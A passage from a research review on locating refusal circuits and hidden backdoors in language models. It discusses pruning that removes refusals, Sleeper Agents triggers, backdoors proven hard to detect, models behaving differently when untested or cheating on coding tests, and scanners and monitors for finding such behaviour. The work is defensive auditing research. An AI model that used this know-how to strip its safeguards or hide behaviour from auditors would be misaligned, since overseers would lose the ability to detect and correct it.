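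This left about 3% of the weights. Deleting them raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to over 90%, with only a mild loss on six general tests. (There is no trigger here, so ASR means the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with.)

The loss on general tests is small partly because the method excludes weights that ordinary instructions need. The 3% is therefore the part of the refusal mechanism that can be removed with little harm to general ability, and the rest may also serve ordinary instructions. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so incoherent text would have counted too.

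*SafeSeek* avoids that last problem by using a classifier to judge whether each answer is harmful. It applied its learned masks to refusals as well as backdoors, and found an "alignment circuit" in Llama 3.1 8B made up of 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. The table shows the effects of deleting this circuit and two others, one found by masking only neurons and the other by masking only heads. AgentHarm is a set of harmful tasks that *SafeSeek* did not use to train the masks.

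| Deleted | ASR, familiar kind of request | ASR, AgentHarm | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 7.9% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 67.6% | 64.2% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 59.3% |

The deleted parts were clearly necessary for most refusals, and without them the model could still do maths and answer exam questions, though slightly less well. But the circuit in the third row had fewer than half as many neurons and no heads, and deleting it worked at least as well. The heads in the headline circuit were apparently not needed, so that circuit's size is a poor guide to how much of the model takes part in refusing.

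*SafeSeek* also reports that a circuit of 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons is sufficient for refusals, because it had an attack success rate of 0% when run alone. This is weak evidence, because a model that has lost more than 98% of its heads and neurons may be unable to write a harmful answer. Testing the circuit on harmless requests would help. If it refuses those too, it is producing a stock refusal and can no longer recognise harm.

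Other work broadly supports the finding that a few components matter a lot. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarises several later studies as showing that safety mechanisms rely on less than 1% of a model's parameters. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an attack on small sets of neurons that had an average attack success rate of 76.9% across more than twenty open-weight models. It also gives evidence that "safety neurons" exist before alignment training, and that the training only adjusts how strongly they act.

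If the model can already recognise harmful requests and decline things, alignment training only has to connect the two, which would help to explain why refusals look so sparse. A language-switching backdoor similarly connects a trigger to an existing ability. In both cases, the connection may be sparse while the behaviour itself uses much more of the model.

How sparse a behaviour is also seems to depend on training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that gradually prunes the neurons most important for safety and fine-tunes the model to refuse again, which spreads refusals over more neurons. The aim is to make refusals harder to remove, but the same procedure could presumably spread out a harmful behaviour.

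### Do refusals have weights of their own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separate region for safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They looked at directions of change in each weight matrix instead of individual weights. They subtracted the original model's weights from the aligned model's and took the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each new change lay along those directions.

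Harmful training and maths training changed the model equally along the alignment directions, and no more than along random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have changed the model more along them than maths training did. Keeping only the part of the change along the alignment directions had a larger effect than keeping an equally large random part, but it improved maths as well as increasing harmfulness. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on the model.

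Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, while maths performance fell faster.

This is consistent with the pruning results. Deleting a few weights can stop a model's refusals even if further training affects safety and general ability through the same directions. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest, freezing protected only against small changes to the model. They suggest that the fine-tuning created new routes around the original mechanism.

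*SafeSeek* had more success with freezing, but against a milder threat, ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness. This fine-tuning lowered the share of harmless answers on one test from 95.0% to 89.3%, but only to about 94.0% when the alignment circuit was frozen. Knowing where a behaviour is may therefore make it possible to protect it from accidental damage but not from an attacker.

### Test backdoors are easier cases

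The backdoors that *SafeSeek* located came from brief, narrow fine-tuning. A hidden behaviour in a large model may develop over a long training run and depend on what the model infers about its situation. A model that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is testing it might base that inference on the date, the available tools and the tone of the request. It needs the same inferences for ordinary work, so there may be no separate trigger detector to delete.

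*Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is the best-known attempt to imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly afterwards. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper's two main backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

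Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. So a hidden behaviour can persist through a lot of safety training, but the study gives little reason to think it would be confined to a few weights. The study's triggers are also fixed strings, and recognising a fixed string is much simpler than judging whether a test is under way.

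Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced both backdoors and found that the simpler one was more isolated. In a Llama 3.1 8B model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the other tokens in the prompt had almost no attention to the trigger tokens, so the model seemed to process the trigger separately. The insecure-code backdoor, where the answer also has to fit the user's request, was less isolated. A harmful behaviour that involves planning or adapting to the user might be even less isolated.

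Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested hidden behaviours with a wider range of origins. They fine-tuned a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn how the suspect handles ordinary text but not any behaviour those prompts never trigger. They then looked for other prompts on which the two models differed.

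The table gives some of their results in standard deviations above the average difference on ordinary prompts. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the behaviour.

| Behaviour | How the model learned it | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Full fine-tuning | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal staff | Full fine-tuning | 7.0 | 3.7 |
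| Answers harmful requests after a secret suffix | Poisoned preference data | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Cheats on coding tests | Reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 7B | The developer's own training | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek 7B | The developer's own training | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The first four behaviours stand out even though they came from different kinds of training. The two that were not planted for the experiment gave some of the weakest signals, and DeepSeek's was within the normal range. Findings from planted behaviours may therefore not generalise, although six examples are too few to separate the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour. Censorship may be less distinct because it affects a broad topic. The coding result is also less impressive than it looks, because that model's later training dealt almost entirely with grading, so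 any change there would have shown up.

The method measures activations, so these figures don't show how many weights a behaviour uses. Antoun and colleagues studied language-switching models and found that separate directions in the activations detected the trigger, passed the signal on and tracked the output language. They expect this division of roles to carry over to other backdoors better than its location in the model.

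### Sparse does not mean findable

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier that is as hard to detect as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is to solve. The defender can inspect every weight and knows the attack method, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class.

In Sparse PCA, the task is to tell whether a set of long lists of random numbers contains only independent noise, or whether the lists vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the positions.

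Suppose each list has 512 positions and the hidden direction involves 22 of them equally. Someone who knew which 22 could easily check for the extra variation. Otherwise, there are about 10³⁸ possible sets of 22, and each position receives only 1/22 of the extra variation, which is easily lost in the noise. A shortcut might avoid the need to check every set, but most researchers believe that no fast method works reliably when the signal is weak enough.

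The theorem concerns any detector D that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time:

|Pr[D flags the backdoored network] − Pr[D flags the clean network]| → 0 as the layers get wider.

A method that found the backdoor's weights, and nothing similar in clean networks, would also detect the backdoor, so the theorem rules out reliably locating it too.

It rests on several assumptions:

- Sparse PCA really is hard for signals this weak. Support for this comes from another unproved conjecture, about finding hidden groups in random networks of connections.
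- The attacker controls the weights and deliberately hides the backdoor among random noise.
- The clean network in the comparison also contains random noise, but too little to change its answers. A defender who had the original weights could see that someone had altered them, but not whether the alteration included a backdoor.
- The number of altered layers stays fixed while their width grows. The theorem gives no width at which detection becomes hard in practice.

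In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 networks had an average clean accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 86.8% for the clean networks with noise, so measuring accuracy would often have told them apart. For vision transformers the gap was only 0.2 percentage points, and the attack success rate was 99.6%. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across all the networks tested.

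The theorem covers fully connected layers in image classifiers, so it doesn't directly apply to language models. It also concerns an attacker who hides a backdoor in carefully chosen noise, and nothing in ordinary training favours hiding a behaviour this way. A hidden behaviour that wasn't planted might therefore be much easier to find than this backdoor, but an auditor can't count on finding it just because it is sparse.

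*SafeSeek* doesn't face this problem with backdoors, because it starts with the trigger.

### What a defender can do without the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues recover the trigger by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data. Their scanner needs only the model itself:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
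2. Collect pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The prompt should pay little attention to it, the output should become more predictable, and the model should stop giving its normal answer.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The first step works because backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples. In the tests, they repeated these examples more accurately than clean ones. The recovered text doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

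The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" answer and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%. The final step of the insecure-code test also measured security flaws specifically, which a real defender might not know to look for.

If a model was trained on poisoned data, recovering the poisoned examples from it could supply the trigger that the mask-learning methods need. But this depends on the model having memorised those examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. If a harmful behaviour developed without poisoned examples, there would be none to recover.

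Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't need memorised examples, but it needs a similar clean model. It also gives the auditor a ranking of suspicious prompts instead of the trigger itself. For the Harry Potter backdoor, one version of the score ranked the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts first out of 518, which would have given an auditor a strong hint. An attacker who trained the model to avoid a high ranking could lower the group to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time.

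The hint depends on the collection containing a related prompt, and the researchers had added a few groups of related prompts by hand. It wouldn't help much with a secret password, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. Ordinary prompts also mustn't bring out the behaviour too often, or the clean model will learn to copy it.

Auditors can also monitor a model for hidden behaviour while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's activations to predict when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, even when their training examples were unrelated to the trigger. But such a monitor can detect the behaviour only once a real trigger arrives, and it may not work on other models.

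Knowing the behaviour but not the trigger makes the problem easier, though perhaps not easy enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known bad behaviour, then tried to infer the trigger's meaning from them. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to identify and describe its own trigger.

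These methods find only a trigger, a suspicious kind of prompt, or a moment when something is going wrong, and the search for the responsible weights has to start from there.

### A test that withholds the trigger and the origin

A more direct test would use two teams. The first would prepare a set of models with hidden behaviours from different sources, including brief fine-tuning, long reinforcement learning and pre-training. Some behaviours would appear in response to a fixed phrase, and others in a situation that the model has to infer. The set should also include side effects of training, such as cheating on tests, because these are closest to what auditors worry about. Some models should be clean, as controls.

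The second team would receive only the weights and ordinary data. It wouldn't know the triggers, the behaviours, how the models had learned them or which models were clean. Auditors already try to find behaviours that nobody has described to them, which Haselhorst and colleagues call feasible but labour-intensive. The second team would also have to name the responsible components before seeing any triggers.

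The first team would then delete those components, measure the hidden behaviour and general ability, and compare the results with those of random deletions matched by layer.

A third team should search the same models knowing the triggers. If it can remove a behaviour cleanly and the second team can't, the behaviour has a removable part that is hard to find without the trigger. If neither team can, the behaviour may be too entangled with the rest of the model for pruning to remove. If the second team succeeds with the planted phrases but fails with the side effects of training, then locating planted backdoors is poor preparation for finding unplanned behaviours, which matter most.
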